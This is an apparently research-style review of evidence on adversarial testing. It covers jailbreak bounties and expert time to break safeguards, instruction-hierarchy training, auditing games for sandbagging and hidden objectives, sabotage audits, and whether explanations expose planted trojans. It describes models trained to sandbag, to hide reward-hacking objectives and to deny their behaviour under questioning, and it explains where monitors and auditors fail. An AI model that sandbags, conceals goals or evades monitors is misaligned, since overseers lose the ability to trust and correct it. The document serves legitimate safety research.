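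The changes to the bounty's rules seem a bigger worry. Starting with the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria and stopped counting their queries against a credit allowance. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that got answers to fewer questions.

Better rewards and more guidance should help testers find vulnerabilities. Free queries probably lower the rate, because testers who pay nothing will send more careless queries, and Anthropic divides by the number of queries. The lower reward for partial success could also reduce the number of vulnerabilities reported. An attack that answers six questions meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a serious vulnerability, but the new rules gave testers less reason to finish and report one. It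 isn't obvious which of these effects was larger.

These changes all came between the second and third systems, so the first two systems can be compared under one set of rules and the last two under another. Neither comparison gives strong evidence of a difference. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at about half the previous generation's rate, but with only two found, the p-value is about 0.25. For the two-stage and production systems, the p-value is about 0.5.

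Whether red-teaming finds an attack also depends on who does the testing. Bounty testers sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools. Anyone who saw only the bounty results would have wrongly concluded that no such attack existed.

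### Training that held up against new human attackers

OpenAI has run a better-controlled comparison, though of a slightly different kind of defence. Language models receive instructions from several parties, and developers want them to follow a ranking in which, for example, the company running a service outranks its users. If the company has told a model never to reveal a PIN, the model should keep it secret whatever a user says. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking under attack. They then had 127 remote workers in the United States attack three systems: the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked each conversation for violations.

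The workers adapted their attacks as they went. Each attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task, and those who beat a combination split a bonus, usually $510. Hard combinations therefore paid more per winner, and workers had little reason to share successful methods. All three systems faced the same pay scheme and the same pool of testers, which was not true of Anthropic's series.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
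|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut success per task to about a third of its earlier level. That understates the improvement, because testers made 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33. The success rate per attempt fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. (Dividing success per task by average attempts gives lower rates of 1.1%, 0.22% and 0.17%, perhaps because Guo and colleagues averaged over tasks, but the pattern is similar.) Attacks succeeded on about 98 tasks before training and about 31 after, a difference far too large to be chance.

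The monitor's contribution is less certain. The number of successful tasks fell from about 31 to 19 with the monitor, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Testers also made fewer attempts when the monitor was present.

This training did protect against attacks that the developers had not seen. Guo and colleagues used another language model to keep probing the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising its attacks, so GPT-5-Mini met new attacks as it improved. The human testers checked the result afterwards, and their findings were not used in the training. The experiment therefore supports training against a varied and adaptive attacker, which is broader than patching the attacks that a previous red team found. The testers' tasks were also of the same types as those used in training.

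Guo and colleagues tried to keep the model from simply refusing more, which would be equivalent to moving the criterion. Their training set includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions say is not confidential. Without these requests, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests properly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. With them, the trained model did about as well as the original on one test of needless refusal and much better on another, which resembled the training data. In ordinary conversation, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

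### How long experts need

Researchers can track a defence over time by counting its vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks safeguards with their developers' cooperation, also records how long its experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second.

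This fortyfold increase between two systems combines progress against known attacks with progress against new ones. Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, but they needed a new one for the second system. Part of the gain therefore comes from the second developer having dealt with known attacks, which any competent repair should do. The seven hours measure resistance to new attacks, but AISI gives no equivalent figure for the first system, where nobody needed a new attack.

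AISI attributes the progress to added layers of safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to more effort at finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Its figures can't show how much each contributed. Using results from a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI also found that differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models, which is evidence against the idea that safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable.

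The progress has not been general either. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of the report, and it describes much weaker protection outside biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives similar figures. Some kinds of request took about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards, although the model was much better defended against other kinds. The time needed for different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The speaker says protection varies between kinds of request because companies have invested in defending against only some of them, which suggests that the benefits have not spread far beyond the subjects the work covered.

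More recent results don't show a continued rise in the time experts need to break safeguards, although they concern other subjects. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's experts have presumably improved with practice, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for attacking the best-defended systems. The defences could therefore have improved somewhat even if the time needed to break them stayed constant.

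*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That cost is a useful barrier against amateurs, but AISI's experts got through the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 before its launch. They found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to a blog post by the security company Penligent that summarises OpenAI's own account of the tests.

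### Repair and redesign

According to Penligent's second-hand account, OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks that AISI reported and added mitigations between those rounds, and AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar attacks. The same seems to happen with monitors for AI agents. In *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* (2026), AISI reports that it found weaknesses in every version of an Anthropic monitor it tested, and that its findings were used to revise the monitor. The repairs may still have made each new attack harder to find than the one before, but the published accounts don't include the effort per round needed to check this.

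The best evidence for redesign is the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of classifier they already used for prompts and let it read the answer as well, without any special training for the new job. If it really is harder to beat, that is because it also reads the answer, not because it learned the testers' particular attacks. The advantage should then carry over to untried attacks that depend on the classifier not seeing the prompt and answer together, including ones nobody in the red team thought of.

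The two later systems also read prompt and answer together, so it is reasonable to pool all three and compare them with the previous generation. The pooled systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. This is a bit less than half the rate, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the grouping was chosen after the fact and changes in models, questions and rewards also affect the pooled figures.

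The production system adds a second kind of redesign by combining defences that fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work they had never used for training. A probe and a small classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than two ordinary classifiers together, apparently because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes. They chose each pair's weighting using the same exchanges they scored it on, which somewhat inflates the results. The attackers were also not responding to the new system, so the test shows how it handles old attacks from unfamiliar people.

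Human red-teaming remains useful, since testing exposed the weakness in the older design. Cunningham and colleagues think developers must keep doing it periodically, because a developer who relies on synthetic tests alone may fit the defence to a limited set of cases. But how a developer uses the findings probably matters more than the number of rounds. For example, finding and fixing a weakness that ten successful attacks share should achieve more than training on those ten attacks.

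Whether repairs stop attacks not yet tried remains a matter of judgement, because nobody in these series kept the design fixed, retrained it on the attacks found in one round, and then tested it against new human attackers under the same rules. AISI came close with GPT-5.5. OpenAI made several updates after the six-hour jailbreak, and a second attempt would have tested them, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying the final safeguards.

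## Whether interpretability tools find what an opponent has hidden

The testers in Anthropic's bounties could only send messages to a finished system. Someone who trains the model can change what happens inside it, and the conversation may then contain nothing suspicious for a monitor to detect. Interpretability tools examine the inside of the model, so they could find problems that the monitor misses. Researchers use auditing games to test whether they do.

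### How an auditing game works

AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran an auditing game with unusually detailed rules, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The hidden property was sandbagging, in which a model conceals its capabilities during testing. Developers choose safeguards partly based on such tests, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few.

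The red team has to hide the property and also show that it exists, since a model that does badly on a test may just be bad at the task. Taylor and colleagues required a secret trigger that raised the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. To test for false positives, the red team also supplied honest models, which could score no more than five points below the original models.

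The auditors then receive the models without knowing which ones underperform or how the red team trained them. In this game, they had to declare any leak of this information. They couldn't compare the suspect models with each other, because the game was meant to resemble an audit of a single model. They did have a weaker model that they knew was honest.

Limits on time and access determine what a game can test. Auditors who can only chat with a model can test only its outputs. If they have the model's files, they can use probes and other interpretability tools, and if they may also train the model, they can see how training changes its scores. Taylor and colleagues limited the red team too, forbidding it to train models specifically against interpretability tools. Earlier research had shown that such training can work, so a real opponent with the same skills might do better than this red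 team.

At the end of the game, the auditors estimate the probability that each model is sandbagging. To win outright, they have to give at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to any honest one, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee finds reasonably clear. In other games, the model always hides something, and the auditors have to work out what it is.

### Finding a hidden objective

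In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which four teams of human auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

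One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features that a person can often name. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active. The game also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's internals, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, so the success can't all be credited to interpretability.

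A detection rate of three out of four is encouraging but imprecise, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%, and it comes without a false-positive rate. Taylor and colleagues note that their game, unlike earlier ones, let the red team build honest models, which would test whether auditors could avoid false alarms.

A later result suggests that finding the objective is harder than finding the behaviours it produces. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached an add-on to an open copy of the same kind of model. They had trained the add-on to make models describe what they have learned, using hundreds of other models with known behaviours. Over 100 general questions, the copy's answers revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on. The answers never mentioned the objective that linked these behaviours.

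### Ten models and 280 hours

The sandbagging game had a trial round, in which the red team made only a token effort, and a final round with five new models. In the final round, the auditors first worked without training the models. They then got more time and were allowed to train the models, but were not told how they had done so far.

| Stage | Auditors' time | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged | Classified correctly |
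|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Final game, no training | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Final game, with training | 80 more | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Flipping a coin for each of the five models would classify 2.5 correctly on average, and flagging none would have classified three correctly. Random guessing would get one or fewer right about 19% of the time, so the auditors' score of one out of five doesn't show that they did worse than chance, but there is no sign that they did better.

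The auditors detected sandbagging models at the same rate at every stage, but they became much worse at clearing honest models, which the detection rate alone would not have shown. In the trial, they gave the sandbagging model they missed a 49% chance of sandbagging. This was below the required 90% but above the 15% to 30% they gave the three honest models. In the final game, they gave every honest model more than 90% and gave 25% to a sandbagging model called Cedar, which they described as "the only model that should be deployed".

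Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated these percentages to meet the winning thresholds. But the reasons for the mistakes are fairly clear. The auditors mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts to see whether scores jumped. Some honest models had odd habits that looked like deliberate failure, and different models responded to different prompts for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. The auditors gave one honest model a 95% chance of sandbagging, though it was essentially a copy of the weak reference model. They had expected a more capable model and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

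### Why the probes helped and misled

The auditors also trained probes to distinguish a model's activations when it plays an honest character from those when it plays a dishonest one. They hoped the probes would also detect when a model deliberately made mistakes on a test.

On Cedar it mostly did. The probe scores were high across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. Analysis after the game found that the scores dropped when the trigger switched Cedar's sandbagging off, which suggests that the probe had picked up something real. (Tic-tac-toe was a puzzling exception, with higher deception scores when Cedar played correctly.)

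A probe reacts to anything that resembles its training examples of dishonesty, though, which may include innocent things. One honest model and the second sandbagging model, Oak, shared some harmless habits of wording that repeatedly triggered the probes. The auditors could see this but had no clean way to remove the effect and check whether any signal remained. Another honest model looked suspicious because the auditors had estimated its normal probe score from a small set of ordinary chats. A larger and more varied set would have removed the problem.

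The probe did not work on Oak. The auditors tested it by telling each model to underperform and checking whether the probe's score rose. On Oak it didn't, so they set that probe aside.

The auditors had one correct and fairly strong signal, on Cedar, among several false ones, and they didn't trust it enough to act on it. Taylor and colleagues think the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions than the methods the auditors preferred. The auditors' caution was understandable, because they had little basis for knowing how often a high score like Cedar's is right. A record of the same probe's hits and false alarms over many games would help them judge this, which may be a better reason to repeat auditing games than the hope that auditors will become more alert.

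### Why one worked example did best

In the last stage, the auditors could train the models. For each test, they trained the suspect model on a single correct answer from a stronger model and measured how much the suspect's score improved. One example should teach a weak model very little, but it may be enough to bring out an ability that a model already has.

Cedar's scores rose sharply, by roughly as much as it had been holding back, and the auditors raised their estimated probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also lowered their estimate for one honest model from 91% to 49%. They ran out of time before training any model on the tool-use tasks, which included the only task where Oak was sandbagging. Training Oak on other tasks didn't change its score on that one, so the auditors lowered their estimate from 93% to 49% and no longer flagged Oak, the only sandbagging model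 they had caught earlier. Analysis after the game found that a single example from that task would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who only wants to measure a model's true ability doesn't need to know whether its score rose because it stopped failing deliberately or because it improved in the ordinary way, but an auditor alleging sandbagging does need to know. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging in the short term.

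They add that models with a built-in trigger may be easier to restore than models that develop sandbagging on their own. The method involves changing the model and observing its behavior, so it isn't an interpretability tool, and its success is weak evidence about whether anyone can read a hidden property from the activations.

### Why results after unblinding count for less

After the game, both teams worked together on techniques that the auditors hadn't tried, and several looked promising. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to errors and hedging in the sandbagging models, and adding random noise to a model's weights tended to raise its scores slightly more on tasks where it was sandbagging than on other tasks.

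By then everyone knew which models were sandbagging. A researcher who already knows this about Cedar can search thousands of features, find one about "incorrect information" and take it as the sign of sandbagging. An auditor would have to pick out that feature in advance and be confident that it stays inactive in honest models, which would have been difficult. In the original model, before it was modified to become Cedar, the most active feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. Blinded auditors could easily have taken that as evidence of sandbagging. Some of the comparisons also used the unlocked versions of the sandbagging models, which the auditors never had.

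The noise results have a similar weakness. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where they weren't. A difference that small may be real on average but of little use for judging a particular model.

The results from the add-on that Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried on Cedar and Oak deserve less weight for the same reason. With the add-on, 33.0% of the two models' answers included a claim of some form of sandbagging, against 15.8% for comparable models that weren't sandbagging. This is a better signal than the original auditors got by asking models directly. But the researchers chose a version of the add-on that they had found worked better on these two models, which a blinded team could not have done.

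### Fifty-six models and a stronger opponent

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one set of rules are not enough to establish a reliable detection rate. AuditBench, an attempt to get better estimates, covers 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or opposing AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, mainly because people are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

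Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model then had weaker adversarial training and the other had stronger. Adversarial training here means training a model not to admit the behaviour under questioning. The agent could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

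With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. With each of the three best tools, it succeeded between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time. These tools use a second AI model to write many varied prompts, so the agent sees far more of the target's behaviour than its own questions would reveal. None of the three uses the target's internals. The five tools that do helped on only one group of models.

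| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change in success from the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | up 6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | within 1 point |
| Conversations | Stronger | down 3.8 points |

With 14 models in each group, a fall of three or four points could easily be chance, and one bad tool pulls the average down. The loss of the tools' benefit on the hardest group is more interesting, because the stronger training was aimed at what the models said under questioning, not at hiding anything from these tools. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

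Some tools did help on individual models. In one document-trained model, the agent found the model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to ask about policy. With each of two prompt-writing tools, it found the opposition in 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can turn up the right evidence without helping the agent. In one case the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, which were directly relevant because the model cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases the agent barely used a good tool or followed a false lead from a noisy one. The human auditors who had a correct reading on Cedar but still recommended deploying it had much the same problem, which a red team would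 miss if it tested only the tool.

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, and a run succeeds if any of ten guesses is right, so the scores don't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a hidden behavior in a model that has none.

AuditBench's ranking of tools should not be treated as final either. Honesty steering, which shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, performed worst. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a rebuilt version found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. That comparison covers only the types of model that are easier to audit. Across all 56 models, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues report 59% for their add-on, about the same as AuditBench's best prompt-writing tool.

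### Implanted behaviours and natural ones

All of these games use behaviours that researchers deliberately put into the models. A behaviour that emerges by accident over a long training run might look quite different inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that narrow training like theirs changes a small, fairly readable part of a model's internals, which may make their models easier to audit than real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help in such games also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

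Szablewski and colleagues provide the best evidence that this matters. They took three harmless quirks (false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations) and used seven methods to train each into small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried four interpretability tools on them.

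The results depended heavily on the training method. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only about 11% of the time when the quirk had been blended into the model's ordinary training data, which is probably closer to how real faults arise. The ranking of the other methods changed from one quirk to the next. The tools did best when they could compare a model with an earlier version, but auditors of real systems often have no suitable one. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for large ones.

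An auditor may also fail to find a behaviour because the model barely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the smaller AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven showed their supposed behaviour clearly and often enough to pass.

The usual reply is that researchers know which behaviours they implanted, so they can calculate how often auditors find them. They can't calculate a detection rate for natural faults, because nobody knows what the auditors missed. On this view, researchers should keep implanting behaviours but do it in more varied and realistic ways. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models produced by many different training methods. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of how realistic a test model is and finds that they correlate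 with how easy the model is to audit. It also warns that researchers could optimise for the measures rather than for realism itself.

This reply seems right but incomplete. The objection is also weaker where there is a real opponent, because a malicious developer who wanted to hide something would implant it too, much as these red teams did. The objection matters more for faults that nobody intended, which could be either harder or easier to find than implanted ones. Narrow training may leave traces that make an implanted behaviour easier to find than a natural one. But Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models to underperform without any reasoning, whereas if a model had to work out for itself when to sandbag, its written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

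### What repetition would add

In both the sandbagging game and AuditBench, auditing got less accurate as the opponent put in more effort. Neither shows whether auditors who kept playing would catch up. The trial and final rounds of the sandbagging game do not form a series, because the models and tasks changed in between and only one of the three people on the trial team was also on the final team.

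The trial helped the red team by showing it which approach the auditors had caught, and the team dropped that approach. The trial also helped the auditors, who now knew the old models' secrets. Before relying on the single worked example in the final game, they tested it on those models to check that it would raise honest models' scores less than sandbagging models' scores. Each round of a game leaves a few more models with known answers, which auditors can use to calibrate their tools.

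Such a collection is also a fixed test set, so developers can tune their tools to it. AuditBench's models are public, and Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 to develop their own tools.

No study has yet followed one team of auditors through many games against an opponent who adapts. The closest is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which used records of research projects rather than model internals. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors examined the full records, with AI assistance and up to 90 minutes of working time per audit. Each auditor did between one and ten audits and was told the correct answer after every one.

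Across all 104 audits, a randomly chosen sabotaged project looked more suspicious to its auditor than a randomly chosen honest one 59% of the time (95% interval 37% to 77%), where guessing would give 50%. At one cut-off, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. At a more lenient cut-off, they flagged 82% and 73%. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of project apart and is 0 for guessing, was about 0.5 at the first cut-off and 0.3 at the second. The lenient cut-off therefore caught many more sabotaged projects, but the auditors remained close to guessing at both.

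Because the auditors got feedback on each audit, a design like this could test whether practice helps, but it would need more than one saboteur. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues had only one, so an auditor who improved from the first audit to the tenth might have become better at spotting sabotage in general or might only have learned that person's habits.

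## Whether explanations help people detect faults under adversarial testing

Most reviewers can't spend days examining a model's internals, as auditors in these games can, so they depend on an explanation of why the model gave its output. Researchers test whether explanations help by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people who read the explanation notice it.

Different forms of explanation should help people notice different things. A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. For a picture, the scores usually appear as a heat map, which should let a reviewer see when the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the background behind an animal.

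Feature synthesis creates new images or text that show what a model responds to. A reviewer should be able to look at them and recognise a trigger that makes the model fail, even if no image in the test data contains it.

Written reasoning is the text that a language model produces while working out an answer. People and monitors read it to learn what the model is trying to do and which parts of a request influenced it.

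Most of the experiments on these explanations are only mildly adversarial, because the researchers hide a fault in the model but leave the explanation method alone. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) cites other researchers' findings that attributions are easy to manipulate. If an opponent also attacked the explanation, reviewers would probably do worse than they did in the experiments below.

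### Heat maps and hidden shortcuts

An image model can learn a shortcut, known as a spurious cue, instead of the thing it is supposed to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

On the more lenient of two comparisons, the heat maps from all 15 attribution methods closely matched the pattern expected of a model that relies on the background, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 out of 1.

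People made limited use of this evidence. In the study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal-recognition models. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one with a shortcut. With the third, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

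Participants more firmly rejected models with other planted faults, such as one whose final layer had lost its training, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. They all saw heat maps, so we can't tell from this study how they would have done without them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added that comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, randomly split them into two groups, and warned only one group about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heat maps, scores for how much the output depended on a named concept, or the training examples that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives participants' median ratings on the same kind of scale, where a lower rating for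 the faulty model is better.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been warned, and that only concept scores led people who had been warned to reject the faulty model. The ratings allow a slightly more hopeful reading, because people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. Still, a rating of 3 means the reviewer is undecided and has not caught the fault.

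The training examples lowered unwarned people's opinion of both models equally, which seems to have made them more critical overall but no better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and they can't be converted into detection rates.

Heat maps can also raise false alarms. In the same study, some models for estimating age from hand X-rays had learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and others had not. When an X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps for the models that didn't rely on it still resembled the pattern expected of a model that did, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 across four methods. A reviewer who suspected the tag could therefore easily and wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed a shortcut based on background blur, even when the researchers were looking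 for it.

The study's practical advice is to use heat maps to check a suspected cue on an image that contains it. This helps after a red team has found something, but it is much less useful for finding a fault that nobody has thought of.

Some later work is less pessimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a way to compare types of explanation when nobody knows the cue in advance, and argues that some types may reveal it. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) builds on the 2020 experiment and recommends first testing how faithfully each method reflects the model, so that users can pick a better one. But better explanations may not be enough, because some participants in the 2020 experiment recommended the model even though the maps showed the shortcut.

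The attribution methods also did poorly when compared with an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture and uses no information about the model. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 of them on pictures that already contained a planted trigger, which a real reviewer would be unlikely to have. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than the edge detector did.

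### Triggers that no test picture contains

Casper and colleagues focused mainly on feature synthesis. They planted 12 triggers (called trojans) in an image-recognition model. One made the model tend to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. Others were small patches pasted into a picture, such as a smiley emoji, or styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain.

The researchers then showed synthesised images to ten groups of 100 participants. Nine groups each saw images from a different synthesis method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For every trojan, participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

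With the best single method, participants answered correctly 49% of the time. If those who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, participants recognised it about 42% of the time. Participants did best when shown the output of all nine methods together, though the margin could be due to chance. No method worked for the triggers based on style.

These figures probably overstate how well the tools would work on real systems. Participants knew that there was a trigger and had to pick it from eight options, whereas a reviewer of a real system doesn't know whether there is a trigger and has no list to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be strongly learned, so they may be much easier to find than ordinary bugs. Nobody examined a model without a trojan, so the experiment could not measure a false-positive rate.

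The most successful methods came from research on attacking models. They search for an image patch that would fool the model and then show the patch to a person, so the attack is also the explanation. This is a reason to use red-teaming that is unrelated to keeping reviewers alert.

A competition the following year tested new tools in the same way. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry beat the 49% record on the original 12 trojans. The model also contained four secret trojans, which entrants could try to identify by any means. Even without a list of options this time, the five entries made 15 correct guesses out of 20, and two entries identified all four trojans (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). The entrants were specialists using their own tools, so the result suggests that some of the difficulty in 2023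 came from the people reading the explanations.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the trojaned model with a trojan-free one, which auditors often lack. Style triggers remained hard to find.

Of these studies, the competition comes closest to repeating an adversarial test of explanations over time. It reused the triggers with new tools, so it measures progress in the field and can't show whether one tool keeps working. The 12 original triggers were also public by then, so entrants could tune their methods to them. This is a known worry with such contests, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports experiments on how over-fitted the trojan detectors on the TrojAI leaderboard were.

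The four secret triggers were new, but there was no earlier score to compare the results with. To learn whether a tool stays useful, researchers would have to retest it on triggers planted by people who had seen it succeed and wanted it to fail.

### Predicting what would change an answer

Picking a planted trigger from a list works for image models with a single hidden fault. Language models do many odd things for reasons that nobody planted and that are usually unknown. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, avoids this problem by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

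Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min" but didn't act as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. A good explanation of the mistake should let a reader predict that renaming the parameters would make it much less frequent.

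To find such cases automatically, the researchers ran each model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviour. For each case, an AI agent then edited the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. The researchers used these results to write claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less.

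A second AI system, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Sometimes it had only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use a tool that reads the model's activations, up to five times. The three tools were activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, which are also used in auditing games, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words.

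The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
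| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Varying the number of tool uses, improving the prompts and testing a second target model did not change the result.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus recognised 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, and correctly dismissed 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%. The tool made Opus more reluctant to say that an edit mattered, but no better at telling which edits did (its d′ hardly moved, from 1.26 to 1.21).

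The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. This may explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A behaviour implanted by narrow training often shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is one of many things already in the conversation.

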